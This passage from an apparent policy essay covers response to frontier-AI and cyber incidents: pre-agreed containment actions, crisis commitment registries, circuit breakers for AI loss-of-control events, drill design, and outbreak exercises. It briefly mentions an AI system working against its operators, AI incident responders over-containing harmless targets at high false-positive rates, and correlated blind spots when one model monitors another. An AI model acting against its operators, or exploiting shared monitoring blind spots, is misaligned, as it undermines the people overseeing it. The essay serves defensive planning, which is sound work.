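Other designs differ on how much people should approve. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes that people agree in advance on a set of reversible actions that software can take alone. He judges each action by its consequences, whether staff can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed it is to manipulation. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) requires a human signature for any change to a system's configuration, and first tests each containment step on a digital copy of the network to check whether it would cause further failures. Testing on a copy is a good idea for large shutdowns, but requiring a signature for every change would add the 33 minutes back, even for suspending one account.

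### Promises made before a crisis

A hospital can pre-authorise its own staff but not the company whose model the attacker is using. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments should tell each other beforehand what they will do in a crisis. Mengesha writes that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, so when prevention fails, these organisations may have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis.

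The argument is that an organisation that doesn't know whether others will act has less reason to pay for its own preparations, because they may be useless unless others prepare too. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games, in which players invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

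He proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file an if-then plan stating the threshold, the action and the money or staff committed to it. Suppose a developer plans to cut off an attacker's accounts when CISA calls, while its cloud provider plans to preserve everything unchanged until a court order arrives. The registry would show the conflict in time for their lawyers to settle it. Organisations could also post a bond that they would forfeit if the threshold were met and they did nothing.

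In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) also proposes that technical experts establish what happened and say how sure they are, while accountable officials decide what burdens society should bear, using emergency powers and thresholds fixed in advance. Xiyue presents this as an early proposal for criticism. The first stage lasts six hours and is mainly for preserving evidence, though it includes pausing access to the model where possible. A stage that long would be far too slow for the hospital.

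False alarms are a serious objection to all such promises. Mengesha accepts that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, addresses the problem by separating two kinds of response. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt share trading or shut down a nuclear reactor, suit accidents that end once systems are disconnected, and staff can reset them quickly. If an AI system is working against its operators, he prefers that officials deliberately authorise one step at a time and keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

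The technician may not be able to tell from the early signs which kind of event is under way, so the first step still has to be one that suits both, such as suspending the agent's access.

The loss of essential services becomes a stronger objection as the shutdown widens. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for cutting off power across a region, because a false alarm could disrupt medicine, food and water for enormous numbers of people. He would make an exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases where people could no longer give the order. He also recommends spending on backup supplies before any crisis, which would lower c in the formula and so let officials justify acting on weaker evidence.

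Attackers could exploit a commitment to shut down by faking the trigger, for example to take a hospital offline. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders, with misleading evidence planted among the real signs of an attack. Whenever they acted, the models found the real threat, but they also contained harmless targets, with false-positive rates between 45% and 82.5%. Newer models may show more restraint.

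Mengesha would restrict who can read the filed plans, which makes the triggers harder for an attacker to learn. Requiring two signs also helps, unless both come from a log the attacker can edit. *SecODD* would suspend automatic authority after repeated errors, but an attacker could cause enough false alarms to switch off the defence and then begin the real attack. After a suspension, the decision should go to a person already on duty.

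No list of scenarios will be complete, and Mengesha admits that a registry could choose the wrong ones or make organisations feel prepared because they have filed something. Triggers based on effects are less likely to miss an unlisted scenario than triggers based on causes. For example, "An agent has contacted a machine outside its task" applies whether the cause is a thief, a malfunction or something nobody has thought of. Organisations might also file impressive plans they can't carry out. Mengesha suggests regular tabletop exercises as part of a minimal registry, but a company can pass one by repeating its promise to cut off an account within ten minutes, without showing that it can do so.

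### Rehearsing at the attacker's speed

Organisers can test the parts of response time that a tabletop skips in several ways:

| Method | What it can time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unannounced drill | Noticing and reaching, on an ordinary night | Staff can take only harmless actions on live systems |
| Functional exercise in real time | All five parts, in a simulated network | Players are already alert |
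| Automated opponent | Whether containment beats an attacker that reacts | It may share the defenders' blind spots |
| Replay of a past incident | When monitoring and staff would have noticed | The recorded attacker cannot respond |

An unannounced drill is the cheapest type of rehearsal. A hospital creates a dummy account, uses it to trigger a real alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and times how long it takes someone to suspend the account. One or two people need to know about the drill so that nobody calls the police or closes a ward. Stevens and colleagues' unannounced attacks showed why such drills matter, because a junior technician took 14 days to recognise the first attack.

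A real-time functional exercise needs a timetable that only a correct containment action can change. The organisers schedule the attacker to reach a second machine at minute 29 and the records at minute 72, and they keep to those times whether or not the players have finished discussing the previous step. The specialists in Hurley's article suggest adding realistic obstacles, such as a failed tool or an executive stuck in a lift. One of them, Howard Foard of Booz Allen, held a tabletop on AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 and warned that the systems responders use to coordinate may be unavailable. The organisers could test how players cope with this by switching off the chat system at minute 20.

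Automated opponents can adapt when players block them, unlike a fixed timetable of events. But if the opponent and the hospital's defensive software use the same AI model, the opponent may never try the attack that the defence would miss. Ghanem proposes a way to measure such shared blind spots when one model checks another's work. The checking model searches for flaws left by the other model and for flaws from independent sources. If it misses 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, the ratio of the miss rates is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two models fail independently. Until someone measures this, it is safer to use an opponent from a different model family and have people choose some of the attacks.

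Teams can replay a recorded attack to find out when an alert would have appeared, as OpenAI did with its record of the Hugging Face attack. A stricter test would send the recording to the on-call screen at its original speed, mixed with a week of harmless activity. Staff would have to pick out the attack, and the organisers could count how many harmless events staff stopped.

### What to measure

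Organisers should start the clock at the first sign in the logs, not when someone opens the alert, so that the exercise includes the time taken to notice the incident. They should also record each of the five parts separately, because the hospital can't tell from a total of 80 minutes whether to buy better monitoring or give the deputy a second telephone.

The decision and its effect also need separate entries in the record. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) notes that an approved action can still fail, for instance because of a firewall error. If the record shows only that the intruder stayed connected, a reviewer might blame the deputy for refusing permission even though he gave it.

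An exercise that rewards only speed would train people to shut systems down too readily. In the *OpenSec* tests, the fastest model, GPT-5.2, began containment after examining 27% of the case, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and had the lowest false-positive rate. Exercises should therefore include harmless alarms, and measure how many needless shutdowns players cause and how long they take to restore service.

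The timing also has to cover other organisations. The FBI's first cyber strategy, published on 9 September 2026, aims to shorten the time between detecting a threat and warning those at risk from days to hours, and from hours to minutes (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Publishes First-Ever Cyber Strategy, With Focus on Disrupting Threat Actors*). Kathy Hsu of the security company AttackIQ asks how quickly the recipients could act on such a warning in a FedScoop opinion article, *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* She recommends recording whether the information reached someone with authority and whether partners received evidence they could use.

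Hsu also wants teams to repeat the relevant test after every correction. Her company sells security testing, but the advice is sound. Suppose nobody can reach the head of security during the hospital's drill, so the hospital adds a second deputy. The hospital can call the new deputy at 3 a.m. to check whether she answers and knows what she may approve, since an entry marked "completed" shows only that her name is on the list.

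One successful drill doesn't show that a hospital can reliably reach an authorised person. A hospital that fails to do so one time in five would still succeed in ten drills in a row about 11% of the time. It makes sense to repeat this test often, since it takes only one telephone call, and to report the slowest result along with the median.

### Slow evidence in a short exercise

Outbreak exercises need almost the opposite design. Officials usually have time to call each other, but for days or weeks each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation. An exercise that opens with a confirmed epidemic skips this stage, as Crimson Contagion did by starting 47 days after the first US case in its scenario. Organisers have to speed up the calendar while keeping the evidence as incomplete as it would be in a real outbreak.

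An exercise could cover sixteen days in less than three hours by using eight twenty-minute turns, each representing two days. Players who request a test that takes two days would get the result one turn later. In the first turn, two hospitals each report an adult with severe pneumonia. In the second, one patient's routine tests are negative and the laboratory has lost the other's sample. In the third, a clinic reports three more cases, one of which turns out to be ordinary influenza. In the fourth, the FBI passes on an AI developer's report of a suspicious conversation, but the report mentions a different city.

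At the end of each turn, players privately write down how likely they think an unusual outbreak is and what they would do now. Some sessions should turn out to be only a bad flu season. Otherwise, players will suspect an epidemic at the earliest sign of illness because they know they are in an exercise.

The case for acting early is also stronger in an outbreak because the harm grows. If ten cases double every four days, there are 40 on day 8 and 160 on day 16, so waiting those eight days quadruples the number of patients. Early action rarely has to be as drastic as a shutdown, though. Asking hospitals to test unusual pneumonia cases is cheap, and officials could authorise it in advance to begin on very weak evidence, while closing schools would require much stronger evidence.

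The exercise can also test whether players agree on the turn in which the 24-hour limit for notifying the World Health Organization begins. If the health department says day 6 and the foreign ministry says day 12, they have found a disagreement that they would not have had time to notice in a fast-moving cyber exercise.

Compressing the calendar hides tiredness, staff changes and forgotten messages, so Pegasus's three-week gaps were valuable. Compression also encourages hindsight bias, so the organisers should collect the players' written judgements before revealing the cause. Players who learn that the outbreak was real will tend to remember having suspected it from the start.
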